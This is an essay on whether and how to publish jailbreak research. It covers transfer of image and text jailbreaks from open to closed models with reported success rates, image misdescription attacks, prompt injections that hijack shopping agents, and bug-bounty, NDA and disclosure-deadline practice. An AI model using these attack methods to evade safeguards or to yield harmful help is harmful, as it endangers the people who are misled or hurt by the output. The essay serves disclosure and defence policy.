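Anyone can develop an attack on an open model on their own computer, where no company sees the failed attempts, and then try it on a closed commercial product. If the attack transfers, a paper describing it also affects the security of products that far more people use. Otherwise, the paper affects only the open model.

Transfer matters especially for jailbreaks. A jailbreak of an open model adds almost nothing for someone who can run an uncensored copy, but if it also works on a stronger closed model, it may let them get help that no uncensored model can give.

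### The 2024 study of image jailbreaks

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models that answer questions about images, looking for single images that would work as universal jailbreaks. Every image worked on the model it was developed on, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared major components. An image developed against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

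They found two partial exceptions. Images transferred somewhat between models that had started out identical and trained on overlapping data. On these closely related models, the score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. Images also transferred from a model to later versions of itself, but the effect faded as training continued. By the last version the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. When the researchers used eight models closely related to a target to build the images, transfer was nearly complete for most targets.

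Outsiders rarely have access to even one model closely related to a closed model, so these results are fairly reassuring. But the study included no closed models. Schaeffer and colleagues report that their own serious attempts at transfer attacks mostly failed, and they stress that they are not claiming such attacks are impossible.

### Why text transfers better than images

Text jailbreaks had already transferred from open models to closed ones, so it was a surprise that image jailbreaks did not. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. All language models read the same words, but an image reaches the language model only after a connecting component translates it into internal numbers, and each model learns its own translation. Altering an image is therefore more like changing one model's internal numbers than changing its input.

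A simplified model shows why this matters. Suppose a network turns an input x into internal numbers φ(x) and computes the output w · φ(x). A second network can give exactly the same outputs with its internal numbers rotated. Any change to x then affects both networks equally. But a change δ to the internal numbers has the effect w · δ in the first network and w · Qδ in the second, where Q is the rotation. If Q is random and δ is the most damaging change for the first network, the effect on the second is typically only a fraction

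√(2/(πH))

of the effect on the first, where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions this is about 1.2%, and half the time it pushes the output in the wrong direction.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, but the experiments by Gupta and colleagues fit the idea. Text jailbreaks developed on two multimodal models had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% on 14 others. Image attacks transferred only where the models' internal representations were already closely aligned. The experiments covered only models with a separate connecting component. Some researchers think models' internal representations grow more alike as the models get larger. If so, image attacks may transfer more easily in future.

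Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested a different reason, which is that an image can vary so much more than a short text that it can exploit quirks only one model has. They roughly estimated that a typical short attack text has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, while an image has about 10 to the power of two million.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested more than 10,000 text jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. Prompts were more likely to transfer if they worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Similarly, *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) reports that image attacks on closed models worked better when they came from open models thought to resemble the target.

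A strong result on an open model can also mean that the attack fits that model too closely. In *JailBound* (2026), text jailbreaks developed on an open Qwen model succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. These are averages of two variants, and the one that seems to have been tuned more aggressively to Qwen did worse on all three closed models. Angell and colleagues used a fixed collection of known jailbreaks instead of fitting new ones to each model, which probably explains why a strong result on one model was a better sign of transfer in their study. If researchers optimised an attack for an open model, a high success rate on that model is therefore weak evidence that the attack will work on closed ones.

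### Later claims of transfer to commercial models

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a universal jailbreak image on one open model and tried it on five others. On one set of harmful requests, the attack raised the average success rate from 6% to 52%. Part of the effect came from the wording that accompanied the image. In a test on four of the five models, the wording succeeded about 25% of the time alone and about 58% with the image. Universal image jailbreaks can therefore transfer between open models that are not closely related, contrary to what the 2024 study had suggested.

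The results on closed models were much weaker:

| Closed model | Success without the attack | Success with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |

All three are small, inexpensive models. The researchers left the most harmful requests out of this test, which may be why some models often complied without an attack. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests, in which the attack got only five to seven more answers from each model.

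*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also reports transfer to commercial models, in tests on GPT-4o, Gemini and Baidu's ERNIE, with GPT-4 as one of the judges. But the researchers made a separate, related image for each of 40 requests, which is easier than finding one image that works for every request, as Schaeffer and colleagues tried to do. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) also reports that images from an open model get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two leading models that FAR.AI could jailbreak for less than $300.

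Image jailbreaks developed on open models can work on some closed ones. The evidence is strongest for small models and for images made for a particular request. There is only weak evidence that a single image could jailbreak the best-protected models across different requests.

### Making a model misdescribe an image

The highest success rates on recent commercial models come from a different kind of attack, which alters a photograph so that a model describes something else, such as a bridge instead of a cat. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used open models to make such images. The images succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

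An attack counted as successful if GPT-6.1 Sol scored the description's similarity to the attackers' intended image at 0.3 or higher out of 1. By a stricter measure, which required every keyword people had listed for the intended image, the success rates were 20%, 16% and 48%. With much fainter alterations, no attack succeeded more than 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models, even by the lenient measure.

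None of this contradicts the 2024 study, because these attacks only had to make the models misread an image, not comply with a request they would normally refuse. Researchers have known for years that images altered to fool one image classifier can also fool others. Many multimodal models probably share weaknesses in how they recognise images, even if they differ in how they pass the result to the language model. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) offers some support for this. It used altered images to make shopping agents ignore price limits, and its attack succeeded 82% of the time on one common type of image-recognition component and between 39% and 52% on three alternatives. On GPT-4o, images developed on a single open model succeeded 13% to 16% of the time, and those developed on several succeeded 41% to 45%.

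Zhao and colleagues warn that attacks like theirs could help people bypass safety filters, but their success rates do not measure how often that would happen. A seller could gain a great deal by making a marketplace's model mistake pills for sweets, but making a chatbot mistake a cat for a bridge would not help someone who wants its help with a scam.

The attacks that seem to transfer best to leading closed models are ones that an uncensored model can't replace, which weakens the argument from accessibility.

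### Attacks that need no open model

Some attacks don't depend on transfer. A person can rephrase a request, or put its words in a picture, and try the result directly on a closed model. Cui, Li and colleagues compared their optimised image with simple pictures of text on one set of requests. On the five other open models, the optimised image succeeded 71% of the time and the pictures of text 67%. Each request needs a new picture of text, but making one doesn't require access to a model's weights.

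The difference can be larger for text. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared several attacks developed on an open model. An older method, which produces near-gibberish, succeeded 2.0% of the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best method, which rewords the request, succeeded 64.0% and 71.3% of the time. Attacks written in ordinary language seem to transfer better, perhaps because every model has learned to follow it.

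*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that rely on harmful examples in the prompt. On GPT-5.4, the examples raised the success rate from 16% to 52% when they included images and from 11% to 47% when they were text only. Increases on Gemini 3.5 were similar. The images were also altered, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, but the text results show that the attack worked without images.

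If a reworded request works about as well as an optimised image, a paper about the image adds little for someone who wants a jailbreak. It adds more for someone who wants a model to misdescribe an image. For example, a seller can't use a written request to make a marketplace's model identify another product as sweets if the model receives only the photograph.

### What an image, a method and a finding give an attacker

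A finished attack image takes no skill to use, but it may not work on the model the attacker cares about. It might also stop working after a routine update to a closed model, even if nobody is trying to block it. In the 2024 study, further training of the same model removed most of an image's effect.

A method with code takes more skill and computing power, but an attacker can use it to make new images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each image has a 30% chance of working on a certain closed model. Someone with one finished image has a 30% chance of success. Someone who can make five has a chance of

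1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%,

if the attempts are independent. They probably aren't entirely, since all five images come from the same method, and the closed model's developer might notice the failures.

Researchers can also improve a method as models change. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported misdescription rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The same research group found that the method succeeded only 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, and raised this to 60% with a new version. The group says it releases code but avoids "instructions or configurations that lower the barrier to real-world harm", though that separation is hard to maintain once the code is public.

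How much a general finding helps an attacker depends on the kind of attack. An attacker who learns that optimised images can make a model misdescribe a photograph still has to do most of the work. But a finding that the model complies when a request is phrased as a certain kind of story is nearly the whole attack, because the reader can try it. Withholding the code therefore offers some protection against the image attack but hardly any against the story prompt.

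### What authors who tested only open models can say

Researchers who tested an attack only on open models can say that it worked on those models and that they don't know whether it works on closed ones. They can't conclude that the risk is limited to open models, and the fact that commercial chatbots also accept images isn't enough to conclude that the attack threatens them.

Researchers can also compare their attack with similar ones. It is reasonable to expect some transfer to closed models from an image that causes misdescription, or from a jailbreak in ordinary language, until tests show otherwise. Present evidence suggests that a single optimised image meant to make a model comply with every kind of request is unlikely to transfer to the best-protected models, but that evidence is thin and could soon be out of date.

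Authors should be consistent throughout a paper about whether their attack transfers to closed models. They have a reason to stress transfer in the introduction, where it makes the attack look more important, and the lack of transfer in the ethics statement, where it makes publication look safer.

A small test on closed models would often be more informative than arguing about whether an attack transfers. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3%, because a 3% rate would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. This estimate applies only to the version tested and to similar requests. Researchers should also try the same requests without the attack, since the three small commercial models in the study by Cui, Li and colleagues complied with 20% of that study's requests when no attack was used. If the attack does work on a closed model, the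 developer may be able to fix the weakness for every user.

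## Publishing attacks on closed models: reports, fixes and deadlines

The premise that developers fix the vulnerabilities they learn about is much more plausible for closed models than for open ones, because one fix can reach every user. For it to hold, a report must still reach someone who can act on it, the company must act, and the fix must stop more than the reported example.

### Fixing one input and fixing a class of attacks

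The developer of a closed model can respond to an attack by adding a filter that checks inputs or outputs, without changing the model. It can also retrain the model to refuse, which usually takes longer, or remove a feature that the attack depends on. It can close the accounts of people who use the attack, but it has to catch them first, and some will come back under other names. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March pays for reports of ways to evade its bans, so the company evidently sees ban evasion as a real problem.

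Blocking one known input is easier than stopping the method that produced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher reports an altered image that jailbreaks a chatbot 60% of the time. The developer could probably recognise that exact image within days. But if new images made with the same code still work 45% of the time, the method remains almost intact. A claim that a company "fixed the attack in a week" could mean that it blocked the image or that it stopped the method.

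Attackers can also combine techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs. A filter that recognises one reported pair leaves 44. A filter that recognises one technique wherever it appears removes nine pairs and leaves 36, but the developer would have to recognise nine of the ten techniques to remove every pair.

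Known jailbreaks can also work on models released much later. 0DIN, a bug bounty business, reruns its jailbreak catalogue on each new model. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, eleven of these jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 before the model went offline in June. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such counts, and this one doesn't measure how much help each jailbreak unlocked.

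### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws. Most large AI companies have one for ordinary security problems, such as a way into other people's accounts. But Barton-Cooper, who works at the research non-profit MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have.

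The largest rewards are for universal jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into a permanent programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Both companies choose the participants and make them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

| Route | What it is for | Who can use it | Top reward | NDA |
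|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 | Jailbreaks that help with hacking | Anyone | None | No |
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety test | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Yes |
| Google's feedback buttons | Harmful or offensive answers | Any user | None | No |
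| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Problems with the model's behaviour | Anyone | None | No |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That looks slightly too strong. Anthropic's help page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats and mentions no NDA, though it is unclear whether the company still monitors the form. Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but its May 2026 rules include an email address for reporting them.

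For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, or which route applied to a particular flaw.

Researchers also face some legal uncertainty. Anyone looking for harmful outputs is probably breaking the developer's usage policy. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the rules of its security bounty, but jailbreaks are outside that programme, so the promise may not cover people who research them.

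Attacks on the user get a better reception. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's agent, provided they work at least half the time. Google's programme is harder to read. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists both jailbreaks and prompt injections as out of scope, yet the programme pays its top reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data. A prompt injection with that effect presumably qualifies. Someone who finds a photograph that hijacks a stranger's shopping agent therefore has a clearer place to report it than someone whose photograph jailbreaks a chatbot. (OpenAI's rule refers to "attacker text", so a researcher with an altered photograph might still want to ask first.)

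### What happened to the reports

Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, gives an unusually full record of what three developers did with reports of the same text jailbreak:

| Developer and date of report | Reply | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April and 20 May 2026 | Nothing useful from the safety address; one researcher at the company agreed to pass the report on | Fable 5, released on 9 June, lacked an option that the attack relied on |
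| OpenAI, 20 May | Within days; support staff passed the findings to the responsible teams | None recorded |
| Google, 20 May (twice) | None | By 5 June, the Gemini model gave less harmful detail |

The only company that replied properly has no recorded change, while the two that barely replied or stayed silent released models that resisted the attack better. A company's reply is therefore a poor guide to whether it will fix the problem. Rivasseau had told Anthropic that removing the option was the easiest remedy and hopes the report contributed to the change, but doesn't know if it did. It is also unclear why the Gemini model changed. A change in Fable 5 does not protect Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, the older models described in the report. The developer of a closed model can also fix or withdraw older versions, but it has to choose to do so.

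Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's general user-safety address and found no other way to report jailbreaks. The rules that give the dedicated address are dated 7 May, about two weeks before the second report. Rivasseau's experience fits what Longpre and colleagues heard from other researchers.

Barton-Cooper had a worse experience with SpaceXAI, receiving only an automated response when he emailed its safety address about a universal jailbreak in October 2025. His email included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and has contacts at others, which helps. Even so, he reports that companies dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for updates and never guarantee that they will act.

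He and Barton-Cooper suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of being sued, because a record that they knew of a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this happened at SpaceXAI, and an outsider couldn't tell whether a company was ignoring reports for this reason or just neglecting its inbox.

These cases probably make developers look worse than they are. Researchers who got a quick fix have less reason to write about it, and those who reported through a bounty programme may not be allowed to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that, partly because of NDAs, neither policymakers nor the public can see how quickly developers respond. The confidential programmes may well work better than the public record suggests, but outsiders can't use them to check the premise.

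The best-documented fix is the new filter for Fable 5, which took Anthropic about three weeks at most. But the government had taken the model off the market, and few researchers can expect a report to lead to that.

Retests on later models give a rougher idea. The method that Li, Zhao and colleagues used to make models misdescribe photographs worked far less often on GPT-6 Astra than on OpenAI's earlier models. Either OpenAI trained its models against such images or the newer models recognise images differently. A new version of the method regained some of the lost success, so any protection the newer model had was partial.

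### Why Google leaves jailbreaks out

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain why their employer, Google, does not pay for jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, so it would have to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same one, which is hard. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, in which case no company could fix them all.

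Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, add a practical reason to prefer the feedback buttons inside Google's products. The buttons record the model version and context staff need to diagnose the problem before retraining the whole model.

Reported attacks can be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox describe reports that included a clear screen recording but still could not be reproduced, because closely related models behave differently and the same input does not always get the same answer. If an attack works 1% of the time, an employee who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it work (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Longpre and colleagues found that developers need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and from where, but most reporting forms collect only the model's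 name.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback buttons and found them inadequate. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they can't describe the method that produced it or follow up, and they get no acknowledgement. Google warns on a separate form for illegal content that it may take no action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes need long-term work, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

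Google's reasons are better arguments against paying for jailbreaks than against accepting detailed reports of them. A company can read a report without deciding whether it was the first. The point about the user's own session fits a chatbot that swears when asked to, but if a chatbot helps its user build a weapon, the victims are other people. Even if a developer can't fix every jailbreak, fixing the easiest ones slows misuse. Brown and Jaycox themselves say that jailbreaks do real harm, and in 2024 they planned grants for selected researchers to study them.

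Their figures also cover a programme that does invite reports. Google received over 140 about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to act, a rate similar to that of its other bounties. Some of the rest were presumably mistaken or out of scope. Still, a researcher who argues that reporting an attack will get it fixed should have some reason to expect that of this particular report.

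### Confidentiality agreements

Without an NDA, a participant in a biological bounty could post a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, and anyone could then use it. Anthropic also gives participants a set of dangerous biology questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with the safeguards it wants them to attack, which would be hard to do without some promise of secrecy. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier bounty in which participants tested a system before its release, when the company could still fix it without exposing any users.

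According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. A secret bounty is better than such a sale.

The problem with the agreements is their scope and duration. Anthropic's participants may say that they took part, but they need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* applied its NDA to "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither rule ends when the developer fixes the flaw. A participant who discovers that a jailbreak also works on a rival's model may not be free to warn the rival, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the same problem could arise with governments.

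Strict terms can also drive good researchers away. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what’s wrong with them". Some jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, which the agreements are supposed to prevent.

Anthropic takes a different view when it finds flaws in other organisations' software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets targets of 30 days for sharing details of serious flaws and 45 days for others, with exceptions for compelling security reasons. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a software update can remove a flaw for good, whereas a detailed answer about a pathogen stays dangerous after the jailbreak that produced it has stopped working. That justifies keeping the answer secret, but not the jailbreak's existence or how long the fix took.

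Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division. NDAs would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could always tell governments and other affected developers. Google already comes close to this for the flaws it accepts. According to Brown and Jaycox, it pays for bugs rather than for researchers' silence, though it asks for reasonable notice before publication.

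Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, announced with its draft severity scale, is similar. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and they can tell other developers. Such terms could still let a company delay publication. In its older security bounty, Anthropic supports the right to publish but asks researchers to say nothing until they have written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation.

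### Getting one report to several developers

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, coordinated disclosure means reporting it to each company and agreeing on an embargo with all of them. Otherwise, the first company fixes its model, the researcher publishes, and the other companies learn of the attack when attackers do.

Reporting a flaw to several companies is tedious. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, which have between 7 and 53 fields and classify flaws in incompatible ways. Three of them allow anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models could plausibly share the flaw.

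FLARE-AI, the free tool they built in response, lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to many recipients. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine the remaining questions, only six of which are compulsory. The tool then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, suggests which developers and agencies should receive it, and sends it to those the researcher selects. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, and an earlier 2025 paper by Longpre and other colleagues informed that choice.

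The question about child sexual abuse material matters for image and video models because someone testing an image generator's safeguards may end up with a picture that is illegal to possess or to attach to a report as proof. FLARE-AI stops reports involving this material and explains which authorities to contact. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this.

FLARE-AI can also send reports to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. The center contacts the affected companies, helps them agree on an embargo and publishes an advisory once fixes are available, so no single company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

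Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. After the embargo, it would pay the researcher from a fund supplied by the developers and publish how long each model took to fix.

Sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking it before the fix, sending it to three gives a 3% chance of a leak and sending it to thirty gives a 26% chance. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default, but that doesn't protect the copies it sends. For a serious jailbreak, it would be sensible to send the report first to a coordinator and the developers whose models fail a quick test, and to public incident databases later.

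There is no evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments improved the form. Longpre and colleagues list FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates and coordination as future work. Faster fixes would also depend on companies acting on the reports they receive.

### How a deadline can help or backfire

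An embargo with no end date depends entirely on the developer's goodwill. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore sets a limit in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. After telling the developer about a security vulnerability, it will generally wait no more than 60 days before publishing, unless the developer is making a real effort and both sides agree to wait longer. The policy counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. If a flaw is likely to affect other companies' models, Transluce may tell those companies too.

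A deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry, but if the developer misses it, publication helps attackers while the flaw still works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 misusers have a jailbreak before publication and 100 have it afterwards. With no deadline, the developer would take six months to fix it. The researcher sets a deadline of two months and publishes when it expires:

| What the developer does | Misuser-months until the fix |
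|---|---|
| No deadline, fixes it in six months | 60 × 6 = 360 |
| Meets the two-month deadline | 60 × 2 = 120 |
| Misses it by one month | 60 × 2 + 100 × 1 = 220 |
| Ignores it and still takes six months | 60 × 2 + 100 × 4 = 520 |

If the developer will either meet the deadline or ignore it completely, and p is the chance that it meets it, the deadline reduces misuse when

120p + 520(1 − p) < 360,

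which means that p must be above 40%. A deadline that the developer misses by a month still does much better than none. The result would be different for a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, because no amount of pressure would then shorten the six months.

A shared deadline is harder to meet when several developers must fix their models. If each has an independent 90% chance of finishing its fix in time, three developers will all finish 73% of the time, and six will all finish only 53% of the time. The researcher will often reach the deadline with some models fixed and others not. Waiting for the slowest developer would delay warnings about all the other models, so it may be better to publish the finding on time and hold back whatever makes the attack easy to repeat.

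Transluce treats most problems with a model's behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation, more flexibly. It asks whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during an embargo, and whether keeping quiet would protect the public. Its policy also has exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially if nobody can repair the affected systems, as with open-weight models. It may give no advance notice to developers that have a record of retaliating against researchers, and a binding NDA can stop it from following the policy.

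### What publication adds to a private report

If a developer would fix a flaw just as quickly after a private report, the fix is not a benefit of publishing. Papers that cite better safeguards as their justification often don't distinguish the benefits of publishing from those of private reporting. To justify publication, researchers have to point to a benefit that a private report would not have achieved.

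Publishing an attack may put pressure on a slow developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such pressure explains why Anthropic has an open programme for jailbreaks that help with hacking but a closed one for biological jailbreaks. After the government suspended Fable 5, the company badly needed to show that it took jailbreak reports seriously. Their explanation is plausible, but another is that openness is more dangerous in biology, because defenders can't fix people's vulnerability to a pathogen as they can fix software once they know how attackers might exploit it.

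Researchers can put pressure on companies without publishing an attack. Barton-Cooper said publicly that SpaceXAI had sent him only an automated response, and nothing in his account would help a reader repeat the jailbreak. A clearinghouse could put the same kind of pressure on every company by publishing how long fixes took for each model.

Publication can also warn users, which matters most when an attack targets them. If altered photographs can hijack a closed assistant that reads email, its customers can disconnect their inboxes until the developer has a fix. They need to know which product is affected and what to switch off, but not how to make the photographs. A jailbreak usually leaves ordinary users with nothing to switch off, but a business choosing between chatbots might still want to know that one is easy to jailbreak, which it could learn from an independently measured success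 rate.

The strongest reason to publish technical detail is that others can learn from it. A developer that sees how an attack works can look for the same weakness in its own models, and researchers can test whether a proposed defence stops the attack. Developers can share some of this detail privately. The Frontier Model Forum has an information-sharing agreement whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much they use it. Smaller developers and university researchers don't have that channel and depend more on papers.

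A published report does not need to include every working example, so Transluce may withhold some of its attack inputs. If the developer later announces a fix, Transluce can test it with withheld inputs that the developer has never seen, to find out whether it corrects the general weakness or only blocks the published examples.

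## What happened when software flaws were published

The last premise of the argument from accessibility is that defenders gain more from publication than attackers do. Most of the evidence comes from software security, where people have argued for decades about whether to publish flaws. A software flaw is a mistake that lets an attacker steal data or take over a machine. The maker corrects it with a patch, which users often have to install themselves.

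### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how AI researchers borrowed many of their ideas about publication from software security. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile, and one pointed out that disclosure delays in software security are often only about a month.

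Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the comparison holds. In their framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other. It also depends on whether they can read and understand the research and supply whatever it leaves out. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. If the publication includes ready-made attack code, the zone also includes people with hardly any skill.

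The same two questions apply to defenders, who also need a fix that works and reaches everyone at risk. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was for each building to give up its master-key system.

Software does much better on these tests. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can spread automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they learn less from publication.

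Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same would be true of AI, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. Systems that detect AI-generated content offer limited protection, since attackers can train their own systems to evade them. Defenders are often large technology companies whose many AI researchers may well have made a published discovery on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, though they did not weigh its other benefits.

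They also gave no weight to the common excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing or that the literature already contains most of it. They thought researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, which is the baseline a conference would use when writing a rule for all its authors.

Shevlane and Dafoe's examples were mostly of AI as a tool for attackers, so their argument only partly covers attacks on AI models. A chatbot's safeguards are more like software, because its developer can change them. But if someone jailbreaks the chatbot to write scam emails, the victims are people, whose defences are as hard to patch as Shevlane and Dafoe feared.

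### Attacks before and after disclosure

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with a patch. The patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. This is plausible because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users are slow to install it.

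The effect of a patch depended on whether the flaw was already public. Patching a known flaw reduced attacks, although they slowly rose again over time. Patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then faded. Attacks on secret flaws had been rising slowly before publication and fell quickly afterward. Measuring attacks just after disclosure could therefore make publication look much worse than measuring them some months later.

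Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied flaws that attackers used before anyone disclosed them. They took malicious files that exploited known flaws and searched the download records of 11 million computers running Symantec's security products to see when each file first appeared. For 18 flaws, at least one file had appeared before the flaw was disclosed. For 11 of these, nobody had previously reported attacks before disclosure.

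The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and the longest lasted 30 months. Attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the computers each. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. Bilge and Dumitras think the most likely reason is that other criminals reused exploits (working attacks on a flaw) that had already worked.

This is strong evidence that attacks can spread from a few people to many once a flaw is public. It doesn't show that disclosure was a mistake, because the study has no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, and without disclosure the original attackers could have kept attacking people who had no patch. The 100,000-fold rise is the most extreme case, and it started from a very small number of attacks.

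### Earlier attacks that end sooner

Researchers who find a flaw usually either announce it to everyone at once (full disclosure) or tell the maker or security companies first (limited disclosure). *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared the two. According to their summary for LSE Business Review, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. A Temple University class summary dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

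With full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because they also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure gets defenders to protect themselves earlier, after which attackers move on to other flaws. They don't conclude that either policy is better. (Nobody assigned flaws to the two policies at random, so other differences between the flaws may explain part of the result.)

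A simple formula shows how the two effects offset each other. If attacks arrive at a steady rate of r per week, and publication makes them start E weeks earlier and end L weeks earlier, then

change in the number of attacks = r × (E − L).

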